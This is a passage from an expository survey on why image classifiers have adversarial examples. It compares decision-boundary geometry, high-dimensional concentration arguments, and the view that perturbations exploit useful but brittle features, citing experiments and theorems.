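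The strongly curved directions were largely the same from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues collected them from 100 training images, kept the 200 most common, and found that the boundary also curved along the leading ones near images they had not used. The first few look like small, localised patches of stripes. The team then measured how much of various changes to an image lay within these 200 directions:

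| Change to the image | Share of its length within the 200 directions, first network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Shares of length add up only after they are squared. For the first network, the 200 directions are 6.5% of the total, and they hold roughly 40% of an adversarial perturbation's squared length but only about 1% of the squared length of the difference between two images. So the directions in which photographs differ most are mostly not those in which the boundary is closest. This fits the nearly straight paths between images of one class. It also means that a map made from adversarial perturbations covers directions in which images ordinarily differ very little.

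### One perturbation for many images

If boundaries near different images have similar orientations, a single perturbation might flip the labels of many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built such perturbations by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to flip an image's label, they used DeepFool to find the shortest addition that would flip it. They then added this to the perturbation and, if necessary, shrank the total back to the permitted size.

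For each of six networks, a single perturbation changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, none of which had been used to compute it. No pixel value changed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The perturbations also worked on networks other than the ones they were computed on. The one computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels of each of the other five networks, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39%. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the labels of more than 30% of new images.

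Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained why their universal perturbation works by the boundary's orientation. They computed the minimal perturbation for many images, scaled each to length 1, and analysed how many dimensions the collection needed. It needed far fewer than an equally large set of random directions would. They then added a random vector from the 100 leading dimensions to images not used in the analysis, which changed the predicted label for nearly 38% of them. A random vector of the same length from the whole input space changed 10% of labels, and the universal perturbation changed about 85%.

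This test supports shared orientation but leaves a wide gap between 38% and 85%. Part of the gap arises because the algorithm chooses the best direction in the subspace instead of a random one. The following year, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) argued in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that shared orientation is not enough to explain the perturbations. If every boundary is flat and the perpendiculars to the boundaries lie in an m-dimensional subspace, then for most images, either adding or subtracting a vector about √m times as long as the margin changes the predicted class. For a linear classifier, m is one less than the number of classes. For deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of classes, and the resulting length is too large to explain the small perturbations they had found.

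They therefore added curvature. Where the boundary bends round an image, a sideways step can cross it without heading for the nearest point at all. Suppose the boundary near most images curves this way, with curvature at least κ, in most directions of a shared m-dimensional subspace. A random vector from that subspace will then flip most images at a length of roughly

1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ,

with lengths in units of the margin, and leaving out a factor that depends on the share of images to be flipped. If the boundary curves with a radius of four margins (κ = 0.25) in 100 shared dimensions, the length is about 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 margins. The theorem needs positive curvature only within the shared subspace, so it is compatible with the negative average over all directions.

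Geometry describes how one perturbation can cross so many boundaries, but not why those boundaries line up. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes work that starts from the network's output instead. Researchers compared how much the image and the perturbation each influenced the prediction for the two combined. A universal perturbation had more influence than the image, but a perturbation made for a single image did not. The network responds to a universal perturbation almost as if it were the image and the actual image were noise. Both accounts can be true, but the second suggests that universal perturbations contain something the network uses as evidence for a class, which a map of the boundary would not reveal.

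### Random directions around a single image

Researchers use universal perturbations to compare the boundary near different images. Other studies examine the boundary in many directions from a single image. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) moved outwards from each image in random, mutually perpendicular directions until the label changed, and recorded the distance and the new label. They used 1,000 directions for CIFAR-10. For handwritten digits, they covered all 784 dimensions, moving both ways along each direction.

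Most directions from an adversarial example made with a minimal perturbation led back to the original class after a short distance, as expected of a point barely across the boundary. One defence exploits this by taking a majority vote over random points in a small box around the input. It recovered the right label for 95% of these adversarial digits and 71% of these adversarial CIFAR-10 images. He and colleagues then designed an attack that had to flip the label at 20 points at once, the adversarial example and 19 shifted copies. This attack cut the vote's accuracy to 1% for digits and 5% for CIFAR-10. Its perturbations averaged about twice the size of minimal ones for digits and 1.4 times for CIFAR-10, so the wrong class's region continues well past the nearest boundary point.

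Even so, the surroundings of these sturdier adversarial examples differed from those of ordinary images. A small neural network given only the distances and the mix of neighbouring classes could tell the two apart with about 90% accuracy or better. Its inventors left open whether a better attack could also reproduce the surroundings of ordinary images.

Their results for adversarial training do not all fit the √(d/m) formula. On CIFAR-10, the robust network's boundary was farther away in random directions than the standard network's. On digits it was closer, although the average minimal perturbation was 20% longer. If both boundaries were flat, the distance in random directions and the minimal perturbation would rise or fall together. Either the robust digit network's boundary is too curved for the formula, or the search for minimal perturbations overshot more on that network. In either case,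 tests with random noise can rank two networks in the opposite order from their measured margins.

### Fifty perpendicular directions

Random directions mostly miss the places where the boundary is close. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for those places instead. For each image, they looked for the shortest perturbation that flips the label, then repeatedly for the shortest label-flipping perturbation perpendicular to all the earlier ones, up to 50 directions. They kept every perturbed image within the valid pixel range. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and tested a standard and a robust version of ResNet-50, a common image network.

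The reported accuracies for different perturbation lengths correspond to the following numbers of flipped images out of 100. Lengths are in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Robust, 1st direction | Robust, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
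| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The search found 50 directions for every image. For the standard network, the tenth direction was nearly as effective as the first once the perturbation reached a length of 0.25. The standard network's perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, while the robust network's became noticeable at about the twentieth.

Flat boundaries cannot produce this result. With ten classes, an image has nine rival classes and so at most nine flat boundaries. Pixel limits aside, the search would find no more directions after the ninth, because any further direction would run parallel to all the boundaries. The boundary must therefore bend round the image or approach it in many separate places. This is consistent with the finding that it is flat in most directions, since 50 directions are less than 2% of the 3,072.

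Because the boundary could still be far away between the 50 directions, Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random directions within each subspace and located the boundary along each by bisection. The distances grew smoothly with the number of dimensions, but more slowly than that number, and they grew fastest over the first few dimensions. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between the axes than along them.

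They conclude that the boundary stays close to natural images throughout large, continuous subspaces. They say this refutes both Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets and Yu and colleagues' 2019 proposal that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. The evidence against isolated pockets is strong and consistent with the connected paths reported in 2018, but the evidence against protrusions is weaker because the averages include only directions in which the boundary lay within the valid pixel range. For the standard network, this excluded as many as 60% of the sampled directions in some subspaces. If the boundary had narrow spikes, the directions between them would be the most likely to leave the valid range before reaching the boundary, and so to be excluded from the average.

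The limit on valid pixel values matters especially for handwritten digits, because most of their pixels are fully black or white and many changes immediately leave the valid range. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. In six-dimensional subspaces for the standard network, 90% of the sampled directions reached the edge of the valid range before the decision boundary. Paiton and colleagues describe the digit results as largely consistent with the others, but the digits give much weaker evidence of a large subspace where the boundary is close in every direction.

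Paiton and colleagues criticised earlier work over the same concern about pixel limits. Many studies choose perpendicular directions first and then clip any pixel that goes out of range, which changes the directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated He and colleagues' procedure on 100 digits, no pair of clipped directions was still perpendicular, and most angles were much smaller than 90 degrees. The digit samples of He and colleagues therefore cover the space less evenly than intended.

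Paiton and colleagues' search is also greedy, because it fixes each direction before looking for the next. A better search could find a closer boundary. That would strengthen the claim that the boundary is near, but it might change the order of the directions and the shape of the subspace.

### What training does to the boundary

Paiton and colleagues repeated the distance measurements on standard and robust versions of a larger network, WideResNet-70-16. The two standard networks gave very similar distances. The boundary was somewhat farther away in the robust WideResNet than in the robust ResNet-50, as expected from its higher accuracy under attack. Both differences were small compared with the gap between standard and robust training. These results suggest that the training method affects the distance more than the architecture does, but both architectures are residual networks, and the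 team had only one copy of each CIFAR-10 network. Five retrained copies of each digit network did give similar results.

Ordinary training brings the boundary closer to the images. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* tracked DeepFool distances during training on three sets of small images. The average distance jumped after the first pass through the data and then fell, even in phases when test error was still falling. The distances were about the same for training and test images, so overfitting is an unlikely cause. Adversarial training largely prevented the decline. Under both kinds of training, misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones.

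Paiton and colleagues measured curvature with the shape operator, a matrix whose eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. They derived it from the first and second derivatives of the logit gap, and restricted it to a subspace when they wanted only the curvature there. ReLU networks have no useful second derivatives, so the team trained networks with ELU, a smooth alternative. They measured 50 images with ten directions each, but only ten images with eight directions each on the larger network.

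Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary curved more within the subspaces of short perturbations than within random subspaces, and more between an image and its adversarial example than between two test images. In the standard network, average curvature near images tended to be negative, as Fawzi and colleagues had found in 2018. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, most clearly in the subspaces of short perturbations. Robust networks thus have boundaries that are flatter and farther from images, so the linear formulas that DeepFool starts from should fit them better.

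Paiton and colleagues also claim to correct earlier curvature formulas. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius. The formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis gave errors in the tens of thousands on larger spheres. As printed, it omits scaling the gradient to length 1, and the same expression appears in the 2018 paper. The published curvatures may still be correct if the original code included that step. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that earlier results may have been correct for the cases studied.

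Their objection to a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues is much less serious. The reported error is always the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions. A formula would produce exactly this error if it got every curvature right but also returned an extra zero, for the direction perpendicular to the surface, and the test included that zero in the average. With 3,072 dimensions, the error would hardly matter. The new method is more carefully derived, but it doesn't overturn the main findings of 2018.

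### Which classes lie across the boundary

The 50 directions also show which classes are closest to an image. Paiton and colleagues measured the variety of these classes by their entropy, which is zero if all the directions lead to one class and highest if they divide evenly among the others. In ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes. For deer, it rose from 1.41 to 1.98. Entropy fell for the other two classes, from 1.72 to 1.59 for birds and from 1.74 to 1.39 for ships.

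Paiton and colleagues read the increase as a sign that robust networks make fuller use of the space around an image, and that the classes nearest to an image are less often the ones most similar to it in meaning. Their own pictures complicate the second claim, because some of the robust network's perturbations were easier to interpret than the standard network's. For example, boats acquired wheel-like shapes when the answer changed to "car". A robust network may therefore have more varied neighbouring classes and still require a more meaningful change to the image to reach each one.

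The increase in variety was also less consistent in the larger network, where it appeared in only six of the ten classes. Variety fell slightly for birds and ships, as it had in the smaller network, and also for cars and cats. With ten images per class, differences of a few hundredths are too small to interpret, and the effect of adversarial training on neighbouring classes is much less certain than its effect on distance and curvature.

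## View two: a nearby boundary follows from high dimension and ordinary error

On the second view, high dimension and ordinary error are enough to explain why a boundary lies close to most photographs. Every classifier makes some mistakes, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, even a tiny region of mistakes, whatever its shape, can lie a short distance from almost every input. If so, finding a small perturbation that changes the network's classification mainly shows that its error rate is above zero, which its test results had already shown.

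### From errors in noise to the nearest boundary

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a less mysterious failure, the mistakes that image classifiers make on grainy pictures. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance D. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The network errs when this number exceeds D, so its error rate μ in the noise fixes the distance:

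D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the distance to the boundary, D, is 0.23. The typical length of the noise is σ times the square root of the number of dimensions, or about 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 dimensions. A 1% error rate on noisy copies therefore puts the boundary about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is. In three dimensions, the boundary would be just as far away, but the noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, which is less than D. This dependence on dimension is the √(d/m) law restated in terms of error rates.

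To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results lay close to the line the formula predicts. Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect from the networks' error rates on noisy images.

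The agreement is looser for single images, because each plotted point was a median over 50 of them. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the search found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted the label "miniature poodle" at 0.246, and the search found it at 0.189. A search with no chosen target found the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary were flat and that close, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri", so unless it made that mistake very often, the boundary there was far from flat.

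Adversarial training also weakens the link. The robust CIFAR-10 network was furthest from the line, with a boundary farther away than its errors in noise predicted. A robust digit network didn't fit the pattern at all. It resisted small perturbations better than a standard network, but in noise with σ = 0.3 it labelled only 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the standard network. It seems to have learned to push each pixel towards black or white, which cancels small changes but not large ones. In that case, the margin depends on what the network learned, and the error rate in noise doesn't predict it.

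The link is still useful for checking the results of a search. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that had only made gradients useless to attackers. None of them reduced errors on images with Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have cast doubt on the large margins estimated from stalled searches.

### Curved boundaries

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, removes the need to assume that the boundary is flat. Among all regions that a noisy copy falls into with probability μ, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface, has the fewest noisy copies within any given distance of it. So if the network misclassifies noisy copies with probability μ, at least half of all noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, however the boundary curves.

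This result applies to the noisy copies, not to the original image. Suppose a network correctly classifies every input within a distance of 5.71 from a CIFAR-10 image and misclassifies every input farther away. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies are errors, and a typical noisy copy lies less than 0.2 from an error, but the original image is 5.71 from the nearest error. A real network is unlikely to have such a boundary, but the example shows that errors on noisy copies do not by themselves imply that the boundary is close to the clean image.

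In the five networks that Ford and colleagues measured, the distance from noisy copies of images to the nearest error was already close to the largest that the networks' error rates allow. An ImageNet photograph can change by an ℓ2 length of almost 5 with hardly any visible difference. To keep typical noisy copies at σ = 0.6 that far from an error, a network would have to err on fewer than one copy in 10¹⁵. Training on noise does not come near this accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images and 77.5% on new ones.

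### Two concentric spheres

Proving a comparable theorem about unaltered inputs requires knowing their exact distribution, so Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) invented a dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Half of its points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

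A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search confined to the inner sphere, where the correct answer could not change, still found errors. The nearest error found was on average 0.18 away from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is again an isoperimetric inequality. On a sphere, the error region of a given size that stays farthest from the other points, on average, is a cap around a pole. In three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of a unit sphere begins at a height of 0.98 above the equator. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√500, so the cap begins at 2.33/√500, or only 0.10 above the equator, and most points lie close to the equator. In n dimensions, the average distance to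 the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n.

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises this limit only from 0.10 to 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of five sizes. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the limit for that rate. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters fell on nearly the same curve as a network with a single hidden layer. On this dataset, the distance depends almost entirely on the error rate, as the second view claims.

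### The inevitability theorems

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to any "concentrated" distribution. A distribution is concentrated if α(b) is tiny even for small b, where α(b) is the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a region that holds at least half of the inputs.

Suppose a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b). Then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Otherwise, at least half would lie farther than b from every error. All but a share α(b) of inputs would lie within b of that half, and since errors make up a larger share than α(b), some errors would too, which is a contradiction. Expanding the region within b of an error a second time takes in nearly all the remaining inputs.

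The theorem covers uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, Gaussian distributions, and lists of independent values. Its only assumption about the classifier is the error rate. It also assumes concentration, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether images have that property.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced the assumption about errors with one about how widely a class spreads. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of all possible images. Let U be the highest density of the class relative to a uniform spread over all possible images. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified or has a label-changing perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε, with probability at least

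1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

If U = 1, perturbations of length 1 are enough for more than 99.9% of images. But U can be enormous. If a class used only half the range of each of 3,072 pixel values, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the bound would stay below zero until ε reached about 18, a third of the greatest possible distance between two images. Real classes are probably much more restricted, since neighbouring pixels tend to match. The bound is weaker still under the ℓ∞ norm, where the formula is the same but the relevant values of ε are small. At ε = 8/255, the bound is below zero even for U = 1, although a tighter version helps when the classifier assigns a label to only a tiny share of possible images.

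To test whether the number of dimensions itself limits robustness, Shafahi and colleagues also replaced each pixel of a handwritten digit with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that the limit on robustness then grows in exact proportion to the image's ℓ2 length, so the extra dimensions make no difference. As the theorem predicts, the distance needed to fool adversarially trained networks doubled when the images' sides doubled. Standard networks became more fragile on the larger digits, which the team attributed to weak training.

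They then compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, to networks trained on digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more fragile, with or without adversarial training. The team concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels. They called the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the norm and how much the attacker may change the image.

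### How concentrated real images are

Whether these theorems explain adversarial photographs depends on how concentrated photographs are. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated this from samples by searching for a region that holds a given small share of the images but has few other images within ε of it. A classifier could in principle make all its errors in such a region and be robust on nearly all the other images. In most settings, the best robust networks of the time were far less robust than such regions would allow.

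*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) improved the search by looking only at half-spaces. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this raised the estimate of achievable robustness from about 82% to more than 93%. By this estimate, concentration makes errors within the budget unavoidable for fewer than 7% of these images. At the same budget, the ordinary classifier that Salvatore and colleagues examined can be made to misclassify every image. Both concentration studies prove only that a suitable error region exists, and no known training method confines a network's errors to it.

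Gilmer and colleagues had already found a similar gap for handwritten digits, as the table shows.

| Error region | Share of digits inside | Average ℓ2 distance to it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space along the direction in which digits vary most | 1% | 6.59 |
| Errors of an ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Half-space along a direction in which digits vary little | 0.01% | 0.084 |

On a sphere all directions are alike, so the size of the error region largely determines how far away it is. Digits vary much more in some directions than in others, and the smallest error region in the table is also by far the closest. For real images, a short margin therefore carries information beyond the error rate. It suggests that the network is sensitive in directions where the images hardly vary. This fits the finding that adversarial perturbations and ordinary differences between photographs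 mostly point in different directions. The 2026 text *From Approximation to Emergence* also concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Other theorems trace the cause to the network and assume almost nothing about the data. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks and most inputs x with d coordinates, following the gradient changes the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists.

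*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) explains why random two-layer networks have adversarial examples close to their inputs. If an input of dimension d is scaled to length √d, then with high probability the size of the network's output and the length of its gradient are both roughly 1. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, so the network is almost linear over those distances, and one gradient step whose length does not grow with d is enough to change the output's sign. This proves Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation for these untrained networks. With ReLU units, a single direction that doesn't depend on the input also works, so even random networks have universal perturbations.

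*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to other activation functions, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extends the results to convolutional networks. Daniely's proof uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations. A random first layer has no preferred direction, so rotating the input has the same statistical effect as drawing new weights. If the units respond symmetrically to positive and negative values, half of all rotations give a positive output and half a negative one, and a slight rotation is usually enough to get from one half to the other. The proof works for any later layers that are independent of the first.

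For a 224 by 224 colour image, the predicted scale of 1/√d is 0.26% of the image's length, close to the 0.19% that DeepFool needed on GoogLeNet. Daniely's proven bound is looser. For a fully connected network with inputs of that size, it shows only that, with 90% probability, some perturbation of up to 2.5% changes the output's sign. Daniely and Schacham trained small networks to tell odd digits from even ones, with images scaled so that the predicted distance, ‖x‖/√d, was 1. For most images, they found a perturbation no more than a few units long that flipped the output.

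A short perturbation, or even a universal one, therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned brittle patterns from its data. Transfer is harder to explain this way. Two networks with independent random weights have almost perpendicular gradients in high dimension, so a perturbation for one should rarely affect the other. Yet universal perturbations transfer well between trained networks, so these networks must share something that random ones lack, probably what they learned from the same photographs.

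### Fragile solutions where robust ones exist

The isoperimetric theorems assume that a network makes errors and derive how close those errors must be to typical inputs, but they do not show that the errors are unavoidable. On the concentric spheres, Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simple network whose hidden units square their inputs. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of the 500 dimensions, and the network classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. When trained on an unlimited supply of new points, the network learned such a boundary and had no adversarial examples.

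With only a million training points, 325 of the 500 coefficients fell outside the range. The estimated error rate was still only about 10⁻²⁰, because coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small for a typical point. The team also started the network from a perfect solution and trained it further. The average loss on new points fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 training steps. Training moved away from the perfect solution because the loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, while extremely rare errors add almost nothing to it.

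*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust solution for the same data, based on distances between points. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always about 1.41 times its radius apart. If points count as neighbours when the distance between them is below a threshold slightly above 1.41 times the inner sphere's radius, a point on the inner sphere has many neighbours among the training points, while a point on the outer sphere has none. A small perturbation to either point doesn't change this.

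*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) similarly argues that training a ReLU network can lead to a fragile solution even though a robust one exists. In those cases, the short perturbation results from how the network was trained, and a different training method could have avoided it in the same number of dimensions.

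## View three: perturbations expose useful but brittle features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that separately trained networks are vulnerable to the same perturbations because they learn the same brittle but predictive patterns from the same kind of photographs. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using such patterns, even if people can't see them. The paper calls adversarial vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". High dimension and ordinary error do not explain why the vulnerability is shared.

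*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two explanations for adversarial examples. If a network is vulnerable only because it relies on quirks that don't help with new images, better training would remove both the quirks and the adversarial examples without reducing accuracy. If perturbations instead flip patterns that do help with new images, the network has to give up useful information to become robust.

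### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over inputs and their labels. A useful feature thus tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful if

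E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where, for each input, inf picks the allowed perturbation δ that does the most harm. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but does not meet the second for any γ of zero or more. The allowed perturbations are part of the definition, so a feature can be robust at one budget and non-robust at a larger one.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the second quantity for linear features. If a feature measures an image's position along one direction, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε, it equals

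ρ − ε/s,

where ρ is now the feature's exact correlation with the label and s is the standard deviation of the images along that direction. Suppose two features both have a correlation of 0.3 and the budget is 0.5. If images vary along the first feature's direction with a standard deviation of 5, an attacker reduces 0.3 only to 0.2. If they vary along the second feature's direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, the result is −4.7, and the feature now points firmly to the wrong class. Useful linear features are therefore brittle in directions where images hardly vary, which is also where Fawzi and colleagues found most adversarial perturbations.

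### Learning from wrong labels

The main experiment tests whether a network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and chose a target class for each training image. They perturbed each image with 100 steps of PGD, using an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the network classify it as the target class, then relabeled the perturbed image as that class. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

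They chose the targets in two ways. Random targets make an image's visible content useless for predicting its new label. Fixed targets move every class to the next one on the list, so every cat is relabeled "deer" and visible content predicts the wrong answer. They also repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
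|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to judge because 118 of the dataset's 203 categories are dogs. If the test set keeps those proportions, a network that always predicted "dog" would score 58%.

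The fixed-target result is more striking, although the accuracy is lower. A network that had learned from visible shapes would call test cats "deer" and score close to zero. The new network gave the true label for 43.7% of the test images and the next class on the list for only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the faint perturbations than from the shapes.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to compute the perturbations. Changes of this size rarely alter a robust network's answer, so they should contain little evidence for the target class. A network trained on these images, with the next class always as the target, gave the true label for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%, because it had learned the objects' shapes.

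The networks trained on the original perturbations also scored 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Their fixed-target accuracy is ten points below the original result but still more than three times chance.

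To test whether shared features explain transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with the ResNet-50. The higher an architecture scored on the true test set after this training, the more often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled its standard version. Shared features would produce this pattern, though five architectures are a small sample.

### Removing brittle features from the data

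Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build a training set without brittle features. They used the activations of a robust network's last hidden layer as a stand-in for an image's robust features. For each training image, they picked another image at random, altered it by gradient descent until its activations nearly matched those of the first, and gave it the first image's label. Any other pattern in the altered image came from the randomly chosen image and so should have had no link to the label. They then trained a new network on this "robustified" dataset without adversarial training.

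| Training of the CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered images | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original data | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robustified data | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, data made the same way with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

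Ordinary training on the robustified data produced some robustness, and the last row suggests that the robust network's features were responsible. Engstrom and colleagues use this result to argue against any theory that one ingredient of training, such as the optimiser or the architecture, causes adversarial examples whatever the dataset, since the network here was trained with all the usual ingredients and was still partly robust.

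The robustness largely disappears under larger perturbations. Crawford and colleagues attacked a network trained on robustified data under the ℓ∞ norm and found an accuracy of 42.2% at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. Under the same attack, an adversarially trained network kept 83.2% and 61.6%. These results are not directly comparable with those of Ilyas and colleagues, because changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the largest budget they used.

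*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also found limited robustness. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, accuracy was about 19% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original result, and 12.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Without data augmentation (randomly shifting or flipping training images), the ℓ2 accuracy fell to 8.2%.

Li and colleagues conclude from the shortfall that robust features are not enough and that the vulnerability comes partly from the model. Crawford and colleagues argue instead that the brittle features came back. They used the network trained on robustified data to make another dataset by the same procedure. If this network had relied on robust features, the new images should have resembled the photographs whose activations they matched. But they looked like their random starting images, as images made with a standard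 network do. Most perturbations that fooled the network at 8/255 also strongly affected separately trained copies, which Crawford and colleagues take as a sign of shared features. In their view, a visible feature such as a dog's outline can be made up of many brittle parts, and ordinary training can produce a network that uses those parts on their own.

Their evidence favours the second explanation, though it depends partly on how some images look. Both explanations limit what the original experiment can prove. A dataset can make a network somewhat more robust, but nobody has yet made one that makes a network learn only robust features under ordinary training.

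### Vulnerability as a mismatch of two metrics

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough for proofs. The inputs of two classes follow Gaussian distributions with centres μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier answers with the sign of

xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ.

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives small differences a large weight in directions where the data hardly vary. The resulting measure of distance, the Mahalanobis metric, comes from the data, while the attacker's budget uses the ℓ2 metric, which treats all directions alike. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the damage an attacker can do depends on the mismatch between the two metrics. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

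Suppose the centres of the two classes are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the standard deviations are 1 for the first coordinate and 0.05 for the second. The second coordinate is the better predictor: on its own it gives 97.7% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for the first. The best classifier gives the coordinates weights of 1 and 40 and is 98.7% accurate. The centres are about 2 apart, but the classifier's boundary is only 0.125 from each, and an attacker can reach it by changing almost only the second coordinate.

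Adversarial training changes the metric that the classifier learns. For small budgets, and for a slightly simplified version of the problem, the learned covariance becomes
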